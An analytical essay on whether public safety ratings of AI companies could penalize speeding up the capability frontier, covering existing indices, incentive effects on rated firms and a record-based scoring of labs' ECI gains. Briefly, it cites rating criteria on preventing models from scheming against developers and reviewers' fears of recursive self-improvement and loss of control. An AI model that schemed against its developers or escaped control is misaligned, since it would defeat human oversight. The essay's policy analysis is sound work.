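# Whether a public rating of AI companies could penalize speeding up the frontier without perverse incentives

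## What current ratings measure and why acceleration is missing

A public lab rating is a grade or ranking of AI developers published by an outsider, usually a non-profit group and occasionally an individual. It is meant to let regulators, investors and the public compare companies without reading all their safety documents. Raters assess what a company does about the dangers of its own models. For example, they check whether it tests if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, whether it has a written plan for a bad test result, and whether employees can raise the alarm without losing their jobs.

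Raters hardly consider how much an AI company accelerates the frontier, which is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. A company accelerates the frontier when it makes a given level of capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. Suppose two companies have identical testing and policies, but one also brings the next generation of models forward by six months for the whole industry. The two would get about the same grade on today's ratings. Whether a rater could penalize the faster company for those six months without giving it new reasons to behave badly depends first on what the ratings already measure and on whether the acceleration does any harm.

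### Three ratings

One of the broadest ratings is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, came out in July and covers nine companies. FLI staff gathered evidence up to June 3 from model documentation, research papers, benchmark results, press reports, and a 35-question survey that five of the companies returned. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (six indicators), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten).

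Seven outside reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. FLI set no weights within a domain, so a reviewer could base a grade on one indicator and ignore the rest. FLI converted the letters to numbers on the American college scale (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averaged the reviewers' numbers for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count for as much in total as the ten on information sharing.

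SaferAI, a research non-profit, does a much narrower and more detailed assessment of companies' frontier safety frameworks. These policies set out how a company will identify catastrophic risks, what it will do about them, and in some cases when it will stop. Twelve AI companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers score each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and weight it by how important they think it is. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Firmer language earns a higher score, so "we will pause" earns more than "we may consider pausing".

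The scores are low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that matched the best provision among the twelve on each criterion would score 51 percent. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard, and they acknowledge its limits. They grade the documents at face value, so a company can score well and then ignore what it wrote (xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised in its framework). They also check whether a process exists, so a company that sets its danger thresholds far too high still gets credit for having them. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, and SaferAI has since updated its public ratings.

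AI Lab Watch (2025) is the project of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. He scored seven companies in seven categories and weighted the categories by their current importance for safety and by how much the criteria reveal:

- risk assessment, 27 percent
- preventing models from scheming against their developers, 21
- boosting safety research, 14
- preventing misuse, 12
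- preparing for extreme security, 12
- sharing information about risks, 8
- planning, 6

Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". When he launched this version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), he wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked in the comments what a score of 37 percent means, a fair question for any of these raters.

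The table sets out FLI's nine overall scores, with the other raters' scores for the same companies where they exist.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 5% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | – | – |
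| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | – | – |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | – | 1% |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | – | – |

Anthropic ranks first in all three ratings, but this is weaker evidence than three independent ratings would provide, because the Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and Stein-Perlman's tracking of safety research for its existential safety domain. The raters disagree about lower-ranked companies. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's rating but much lower in the other two. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to what each rating covers: Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while the other raters also credit research output and the documentation of individual models.

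These ratings differ, but all of them are practice scores, meaning grades for what a developer does about safety, such as testing, policies and disclosure. An impact score would instead measure how much a developer changes the total risk, compared with a world in which it acted otherwise. A company with excellent practices may still add a good deal of risk if it speeds up the whole field, while one with poor practices and a mediocre model may add little, because others have already built everything it builds.

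### Where speed could have come in

None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index measures a company's effect on the speed of AI development. A few come close, covering whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, whether it supports or opposes safety legislation, and whether it has published a credible strategy for avoiding catastrophe if it succeeds in building very capable AI, including plans for keeping such systems under control. The safety frameworks domain also covers promises to pause. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to stop unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

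All of these concern statements, plans and promises. A company could do well on every one of them while doubling its rate of progress. FLI chooses which companies to grade partly by their raw capability, but doesn't include capability in the grade.

SaferAI's criteria come close to addressing acceleration at one point. Stelling and colleagues hold that a framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment if it cannot put adequate controls in place. That commitment applies only when controls fall short, and it doesn't limit how fast the company reaches that point. A small item in AI Lab Watch arguably comes closer than anything in the larger ratings. Under risk information, Stein-Perlman wants companies to share what they know about incidents, risks and capabilities, "but not share some capabilities research", probably because such research helps everyone build stronger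 models sooner. The item is part of a category worth 8 percent of the total.

Acceleration may also affect the grades through the reviewers' discretion. The Future of Life Institute reports that, in the existential safety domain, multiple reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI systems build their own successors, and saw in this a risk of irreversible loss of control. Both companies still got a D+ in that domain, the joint highest grade. Outsiders can't check whether any reviewer took off points for racing, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The four companies its conclusion calls "leaders racing hardest toward the capability frontier" are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are also the top four in its ranking.

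FLI set out to grade practices, so this isn't a contradiction. But a reader who takes the ranking as a guide to which companies make the world safer is misreading it, because the reviewers did not measure that.

Ratings omit acceleration partly because evidence of it is lacking. FLI chose its indicators based on what companies disclose and where it could identify meaningful differences between them. Companies post their testing policies online, but nobody publishes the counterfactual estimate that a rating of acceleration would need, which is how much later the frontier would have reached its present level without a given company.

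It is also unclear how much such a grade would matter if FLI simply added it. Suppose, for illustration, that the index had a seventh domain for acceleration, with the same weight as each of the other six, and the reviewers gave Anthropic an F in it. Anthropic's overall score would fall from 2.66 to 2.28, OpenAI's current score.

### The case for counting it

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that tops all three ratings. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought it right to found the company. In his theory, which he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company publishes its safety methods, shows that responsible practices are workable, and attracts talented people, and competitors then copy it to keep up. He says he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic,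 and that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

He writes that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension, says that Anthropic has tried to navigate it for six years, and admits to many mistakes.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company on the grounds that it could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. This claim about impact depends on both the company's good example, which lowers risk, and its speed, which raises risk if speed is harmful. Practice scores give information only about the example, so a rater who reports nothing else records the benefits of Anthropic's strategy and omits the downside that Amodei himself acknowledges. The same is true for any other leading company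 with decent safety practices.

Leaving out acceleration can also hurt a company that holds back. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, it gets almost no credit for this under current ratings. A rater who measured acceleration could check the claim and, if it was true, give the company credit.

No one appears to have published a worked-out scoring scheme based on this argument. There are only scattered complaints, none of which includes a formula. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the Effective Altruism Forum thread where Stein-Perlman presented the first version of his site, came fairly close. The commenter noted that the site rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad companies based on their activities, while their place in the ecosystem was "just really bad for safety". The commenter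 was comparing them with AI teams inside large technology companies, where AI is one source of revenue among many. This is essentially the distinction between practice and impact, though the commenter had incentives in mind and did not explicitly mention speed.

The other complaints come from people close to the index. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index quotes two of its seven reviewers. Russell says the capabilities race "has become more extreme", and David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans scandalous as they race toward recursive self-improvement. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in its press release that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. All three regard the race as a central danger, but the index has no indicator for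 it.

### Is acceleration harmful?

All this assumes that making AI arrive sooner is bad, which many people in the field dispute.

The argument against speeding up the frontier is that it leaves less time to prepare. Researchers need time to work out how to control more capable systems, testers need time to examine each model, and legislatures are slow. If a company brings a capability forward by six months, everyone who has to prepare for it loses six months. Stelling and colleagues give a reason this matters more for AI than for most technologies. Older high-risk industries learned safety from their accidents, but some AI harms could be global or irreversible, so the safeguards have to exist before the capability does. Capabilities may also improve quickly and unpredictably. The Future of Life Institute's survey of companies found a small example of testing finishing late. OpenAI disclosed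 that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

One weakness of this evidence is that it comes largely from people who were already worried. Axios points out that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. More importantly, nobody in this group has measured how much a month of delay improves safety. It could be a lot, or it could be very little if researchers mostly learn how to control powerful systems by studying them, because the extra months would then come before the useful work can start. Amodei leans toward this second view when he says that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly.

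Amodei is also the main exponent of the view that a cautious leader lowers risk. On this view, someone will be at the frontier anyway, so it should be a company that tests its models, publishes what it learns and can get its competitors to raise their standards. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The argument is weakest on how much being in the lead contributes. In a footnote, he says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, though less powerfully. If a company close behind the leader gets most of the benefit, then moving into first place adds little safety and still speeds up the field.

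The evidence for the upward pull is also thin. It is mainly Amodei's own account of his recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. There is some evidence that the pull can also be downward. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause unilaterally "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". That is one person's judgment, but if other companies copy the leader, they can presumably copy its retreats too.

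Another objection is that a delay leads to a larger jump later. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available for training doubles every year, and that companies release a new model every year that uses twice as much as the last. If everybody stops training for three years while chip factories keep running, the next model uses eight times as much, and society has to absorb in one step what it would otherwise have met in three. Smaller steps give people a chance to notice problems while they are still small.

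This is a reasonable worry about a general halt that leaves chip production alone. It applies less to a slowdown by a single company, because its competitors would keep releasing intermediate models. If they did not, that company was setting the pace for everyone, which is the premise of a penalty for acceleration.

Finally, delay forgoes benefits. Amodei, who began as a biologist, came to AI because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments for major diseases. If he is right about what AI can do for medicine, science and poverty, people will die during any delay whom earlier AI would have saved. A month of delay is worthwhile if the drop in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the loss, exceeds the good that the extra month of AI would have done. These quantities are hard to estimate, so two people who agree on every fact about a company's testing can still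 reach very different numbers and disagree about whether its speed deserves a penalty or a reward. Amodei also sees a risk that authoritarian states will build powerful AI before democracies do, which he considers unacceptable.

The two camps have nonetheless moved closer together. Amodei still rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he now says he is convinced that developers need to slow down at this stage, and he wants legislation that would pace the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All of them make this conditional on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms that outsiders can verify. Hardly anyone in this exchange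 claims that speed is harmless, but they disagree about whether one company should slow down while the others carry on.

A rater who takes points off Anthropic or OpenAI for advancing the frontier is claiming that the company should have held back even though its competitors did not, and that the world would be safer if it had. The rater could partly avoid making this claim by printing the estimate of acceleration beside the practice grade, without subtracting points, and letting readers decide how much weight to give it.

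Raters have taken sides before, though. FLI already credits companies for endorsing a prohibition on superintelligence, which is a contested political position. Mistral, which came last in FLI's index, told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight developers, who publish their models for others to run and modify. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk. Mistral has an obvious motive for saying this, but even if it is wrong, the choice of indicators was not neutral.

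## How a public grade changes what a company does

None of the organizations that grade AI companies can fine a developer or hold back a model, so they rely on other people to give a bad grade consequences. The Future of Life Institute wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards by making safety practices visible and comparable. For that to work, people the company needs must read the grade and treat the company differently because of it. The company then changes something to score better next time, and unless it has other reasons to act, it will change whatever is easiest.

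### Who acts on a grade

A public grade probably affects companies most through recruiting, since a leading researcher can usually choose between several companies. The main first-hand evidence is Amodei's account of Anthropic's new hires telling rival companies why they turned those companies down. He says that this works "almost without fail", but he calls the practice the hires cite only "X", so outsiders can't check the claim against a real case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that it can mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, and the company they turned down may then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

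Recruits seem less likely to use speed in this way. Someone who turned down OpenAI for pushing the frontier too fast would have little reason to join Anthropic instead, and many researchers presumably want to work on the strongest models. To affect hiring, a bad grade for acceleration would have to send people to companies further behind or out of the field.

Customers seem to matter less. Amodei says only that they "sometimes" have a similar effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), in which academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, offers weak evidence of this effect. The three companies it found most open, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than people with a chatbot subscription. But when a company speeds up, its customers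 get a better model sooner, so most of them have no selfish reason to punish it.

Investors have responded to bad publicity in other industries. García López, Sterner and Afsah (2004), in *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution*, cite a study of 130 American firms in which bad publicity about pollution coincided with falling share prices, and the firms whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions most. They point out that this can work even if a banker doesn't care about pollution, as long as the banker fears that other people do. Privately held AI companies have no daily share price, however, and people who invest in a frontier developer are mostly paying for growth, so some of them might see a penalty for speed as a reason to invest.

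Legislators are slower to act, but they can turn an indicator into a legal duty. Wan and colleagues say that the first edition of their index influenced the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. This is their own assessment, and legislators might have required the same disclosures anyway. Legislators are probably the most promising audience for a grade on speeding up the frontier, because they can bind a company's competitors at the same time.

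A grade may also help people inside the company who already wanted to do better. Wan and colleagues report that after the second edition of the transparency index, some companies set up internal processes for deciding what to disclose. Someone at those companies now had the job of answering the index's questions, which probably made it easier to argue for publishing the answers.

### Effort moves to what the rater can see

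If these channels work and the company wants a better grade, it may improve the things the rater measures at the expense of the things the rater can't measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991, for an employee with several tasks that compete for time. If the employer pays a bonus for the task that is easy to measure, the employee spends more time on it and less on the others, even if the others matter just as much.

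Imagine a safety team of ten people. Some write documents that a rater can read. The rest investigate odd behavior in models during training, which no outsider sees. The first person on each task adds 10 points of safety, the second adds 9, the third 8, and so on, because people do the most useful work first. The company cares about safety, so it splits the team evenly, for a total of 80 points.

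Once a rater grades the company, the better grade is worth 4 extra points to it for each person who writes documents. The company moves two investigators to writing. A seventh writer adds 4 points of safety and 4 of reputation, more than the 7 points from a fourth investigator. An eighth writer would add only 7 points, less than the 8 from the third investigator, so the company stops at seven writers.

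| | Writers | Investigators | Safety from documents | Safety from investigations | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Rating, same team | 7 | 3 | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| Rating, two more hires | 8 | 4 | 52 | 34 | 86 |

With the same team, the part the rater can see improves by almost a quarter, but the company becomes less safe. In the last row, the rating also persuades the company to hire two more people, and everyone is better off than without the rating, even though the new team still leans toward documents. So a rating does good if it brings in enough new effort, but can do harm if it only shifts existing effort. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, it is sometimes best to pay no bonus.

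The Future of Life Institute acknowledges part of this problem. It says it may undervalue things that are crucial but hard to measure, such as a company's safety culture, because it focuses on practices it can observe and document.

### Heart surgeons and factories

Ratings of American heart surgery are one of the clearest cases of a rating backfiring. New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published similar figures that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors knew things about their patients that the data didn't record. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures by turning away people they expected to do badly.

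*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether surgeons did this. Earlier studies had found large improvements in New York, but they counted only patients who had the operation, and a surgeon who avoids the sickest patients lowers the death rate in that group without saving anyone. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed about 1.77 million elderly people who came to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little choice about who arrives with one. The researchers then compared changes in treatment and health in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in the other states over the same years.

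They found that surgeons had shifted toward healthier patients. Bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent less ill relative to those elsewhere, as measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients did not. The number of bypass operations rose, with all of the increase among healthier patients. Among sicker heart attack patients, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. One version of the analysis also found that their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points, but another found no significant change.

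The report cards also did some good. More of the severely ill heart attack patients ended up in teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data stop in 1994, so they would have missed any slow improvement in surgeons' skills. But their finding fits a survey the paper cites, in which 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

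Indonesia had more success with its factories. In June 1995 its environmental agency launched a rating program called PROPER for the plants that polluted rivers most. The plants it selected had to take part. A plant got black if it made virtually no effort to control pollution, red if it tried but missed the legal standard, blue if it met the standard, and green if it did much better. The agency reserved gold for international excellence and never awarded it. It told 187 plants their color privately and gave them six months before it published. The program had no other penalties or rewards, as García, Afsah and Sterner note, so any effect had to come from the information.

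García López and colleagues compared monthly readings from about 80 rated plants and 56 unrated ones between 1993 and 1997. They estimate that the program cut the concentration of pollutants in wastewater from plants with poor records by about 32 percent. The evidence for plants that already met the standard was too weak to support a conclusion. Shame probably explains some of the reduction, since plants with good records had little to fear. *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?* (Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda, 2004), which surveyed the plants, suggests that the program also worked by giving factory managers better information about their own plants.

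The Indonesian result has weaknesses. The agency did not choose the rated plants at random, and it measured the concentration of pollutants, so a plant could have improved its color by adding water. García López and colleagues checked this where they had data and found that water flows rose by only about 10 percent, too little to explain the fall in concentration. Plants also reported lower figures for one of the two pollution measures than the agency found in its own readings.

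The gains were also fragile. Of the 168 plants that the agency rated in every round, 109 were black or red at the start and 80 in July 1997. By June 1998, with the Asian financial crisis at its worst, the number had risen to 92. Managers seem to have stopped worrying about their ratings when their companies' survival was at risk.

These two cases probably came out differently because of what the rater could measure. The Indonesian agency measured something close to the harm itself, and its own staff took more than 70 percent of the readings at the worst plants. A hospital could improve its figures by sending its hardest patients elsewhere, but a factory had no comparable way to get rid of its wastewater. Ratings of AI companies look more like the hospital case. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

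### The transparency index as a test

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the nearest thing to a test of how a public grade changes what AI companies do, because researchers have published it three times with the same goal. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives that goal as getting developers to share more.

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that sent a report | Average score | Highest score |
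|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | – | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that average scores rose in all three areas it covers, on the same 100 questions as the year before. But the researchers had also changed how they collected information. In 2023 they searched for it themselves, and in 2024 they asked companies to send reports, which the researchers then published. On average, each company disclosed something new on about 17 questions. Some of this information was valuable, such as how much computing power the company had used for training, but some was easy to disclose. Several companies, for example, earned points on data labor by clarifying that they didn't use any.

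In 2025 the average fell 17 points, almost back to its earlier level, but the researchers had rewritten the questions and made the scoring stricter. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, and 55 were new. A company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", and now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The drop therefore doesn't show that companies' transparency fell by the same amount.

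Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. Harder questions alone also can't explain why companies that faced the same new questions lost such different amounts. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

Five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The pattern was similar in Indonesia, where the worst plants made the clearest gains.

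The Future of Life Institute's grades also show little sign that being rated leads companies to improve. Of the eight companies it had also graded the previous winter, four got a lower grade in summer 2026, three got the same one, and only Meta improved. The institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the two rounds, so the grades are not directly comparable. Nobody knows how these companies would have behaved without ratings, because there is no group of similar, unrated companies to compare them with.

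### Four responses

A company that wants to avoid a bad grade can improve, as companies in Indonesia did by cleaning up their wastewater. The transparency index is a smaller example. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made security promises to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they protect their models from theft. By the 2025 edition, 8 of the 13 companies in the index had published this information, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the change to the index. Published security measures may still be poor, but outsiders can at least ask questions about them.

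Cosmetic improvements are easier to make. Several of the Future of Life Institute's indicators measure whether a company has signed or published something. Mistral and Z.ai both signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which included publishing a safety framework, but neither had published one by the time of the summer 2026 index. The institute records both facts and lets the reviewers decide how much the signature should count. Anthropic also gets credit for publishing the standing instructions it gives its models, although the published version omits the part that describes the tools available to the model. Mowshowitz expects that any company that wanted to game a risk report could do so without much difficulty. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one.

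A company can also move the harm somewhere the rater doesn't check, as the surgeons did when they turned away the sickest patients. This is worse than cosmetic improvement, because the harm may grow while the grade improves. AI developers could do something similar by keeping their strongest models inside the company.

Finally, a company can refuse to take part. In 2024, 14 companies sent reports to the transparency index. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and only 7 agreed to take part. One that declined said it doesn't consider itself an AI developer. Another said this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the top-scoring company also sells to businesses. A third said it was too busy. The researchers used public material to score six of the companies that declined and left out the other ten. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were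 among those ten, so they avoided a score by declining.

The Future of Life Institute discourages refusal a little, because it grades every company it selects and counts answering its survey as an indicator. Even so, four of the nine companies gave no answers in 2026: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time since the index began, xAI. These four also ranked lowest, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Silence may have lowered their grades by depriving reviewers of evidence, or companies with little to show may have seen no point in answering.

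### What to expect from a penalty on speed

Avoiding a penalty for accelerating the frontier would cost a company much more than writing a policy document. Suppose a better grade is worth $50 million to a company in easier recruiting and extra sales. If the company can earn that grade with a new policy document that costs $1 million in staff time, it will write the document. But suppose it can earn the grade only by holding back a new model for three months, and the model would bring in $200 million a month. The delay would cost $600 million, so a company that cared only about money would not wait unless the grade were worth at least twelve times as much.

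The illustration may overstate the penalty's effect, because it assumes that slowing down earns the company some goodwill. Customers, investors, and researchers who want to work on the best model mostly gain from speed. The leading developers would also all be at the bottom of a ranking that penalized speed. If large companies mainly want to avoid standing out, as Wan and colleagues suspect, a bad grade would not embarrass them much if all their closest rivals got one too.

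A pledge to pause unilaterally is one of the few safety commitments that could cost a leading developer a lot of revenue. The four top-ranked companies retreated from their pledges while the Future of Life Institute was grading them, yet Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after its retreat. Because the overall grade averages six domains, one bad decision can easily leave it unchanged. A separate grade for speed would at least make such a retreat visible.

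Companies sometimes give up money for safety, but when Amodei describes Anthropic's sacrifices, he credits the company's mission and not its grades. For a company that already wants to slow down, a public grade could help its leaders justify the cost to investors and staff. A company without that motive would first try responses that cost less than slowing down. It could publish a policy on responsible pacing, stop talking about its goals, or make its progress harder to see from outside.

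However, a rater may be able to measure speed without asking the company. Anyone can test a released model, just as the Indonesian agency could test a river. Publishing a policy wouldn't change the model's capabilities, and refusing to answer a survey wouldn't do much to hide them. This makes a speed score harder to fake than most practice scores, at least for released models, but it doesn't make slowing down any cheaper. In the illustration, a grade worth $50 million covers the cost of about a week's delay. That might be long enough for an outside tester to finish, but it would hardly change when the next generation of models arrives.

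## Scoring a developer's contribution to the capability frontier

To penalize speed, a rater first needs a number for each company's capability contribution, the part of the frontier's advance that the rating attributes to that company. A simple way to get one is to pick a measure of capability and list every model that set a new record on it. The rater credits each model's developer with the difference between the new record and the old one, then adds up each developer's gains over the period.

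The sum only shows who reached each score first. It doesn't estimate how soon somebody else would have reached it, so it measures who moved the frontier but not exactly who accelerated it.

### Adding up the records

The most suitable measure is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score per model. *The Epoch Brief* of July 8, 2026 announced an analysis of how long each top-scoring model had kept its lead. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

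The table is a reconstruction of that list, with gains calculated from Epoch's scores. When a company released several record-breaking versions on the same day, the table includes only the highest-scoring one.

| Released | Model | Developer | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 125.82 | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.86 | 1.04 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.57 | 0.71 |
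| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.78 | 1.21 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.22 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.56 | 6.56 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.74 | 6.18 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.92 | 2.18 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.10 | 2.18 |
| June and August 2025 | o3-pro, then GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.90 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.48 | 0.48 |
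| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.43 | 2.95 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.72 | 1.29 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.55 | 0.83 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.85 | 0.30 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.91 | 2.06 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.29 | 3.38 |

The frontier rose by 35.47 points. OpenAI's models account for 27.25 of them (77 percent), Google's for 5.13 (14 percent) and Anthropic's for 3.09 (9 percent). No other developer gets any points, including xAI, whose Grok 4 scored 147.10 in July 2025, exactly what OpenAI's o3 had scored three months earlier.

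More than a third of the total comes from o1-mini and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The shares therefore depend heavily on the start date. Epoch begins with GPT-4 because it has little data on earlier models, so OpenAI gets no credit for GPT-4 itself. A rater who published every year would presumably count only recent gains. If the count starts with GPT-5, OpenAI's share drops to 67 percent, Google's rises to 26 and Anthropic's falls to 7.

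Anthropic would do well under such a score. It already has the highest scores for its practices, and by this measure it has pushed the frontier less than either of its main rivals. That will surprise some people, since its models are often described as the best available, and it partly reflects the choice of measure.

### What a point is worth

No two models take exactly the same tests, and the older tests become too easy to tell new models apart. Epoch's method, which Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* presents as an early attempt at stitching benchmarks together, deals with this by treating models like students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

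expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a benchmark's slope is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Models one, two and three units more capable should score 73, 88 and 95 percent, respectively. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. Because many models share some benchmarks, this method can compare two models that have none in common.

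Finally, Epoch rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This doesn't affect the companies' shares, because it changes each gain and the total in the same proportion.

Epoch AI says that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this equality comes from the formula. In the example, going from 73 to 88 percent counts as the same amount of progress as going from 88 to 95 because of the curve's shape. A somewhat different S-shaped curve might fit the results about as well. It would rank the models in much the same order but change the distances between them, and a record-based score is a sum of such distances.

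Counting records and ignoring the distances gives OpenAI 12 of the 17 (71 percent), Anthropic three (18 percent) and Google two (12 percent). OpenAI is still far ahead, but Anthropic ranks above Google instead of below it, because Google's two records were large and Anthropic's three were small. A rater shouldn't score companies this way, because a company that split one big upgrade into ten small releases would get ten records for the same total in points.

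The choice of benchmarks also affects the distances. Around the time of the o1 models, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Some of the 12.74 points that o1-mini and o1 earned may therefore reflect a change in the tests. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks or publish only flattering results. Epoch limits the effect of selective publication by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it concedes that it may overestimate models whose developers optimized for the tests. A highly specialized model may score low even if it is excellent in its field.

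Google DeepMind, one of the companies a rater would score, funded the work behind the index, and its researchers collaborated on it. Nothing in the results looks tilted toward Google, but a rater would want to disclose this conflict of interest before a competitor raised it.

### Counting in hours

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch says that when it launched ECI, a 5-point increase roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

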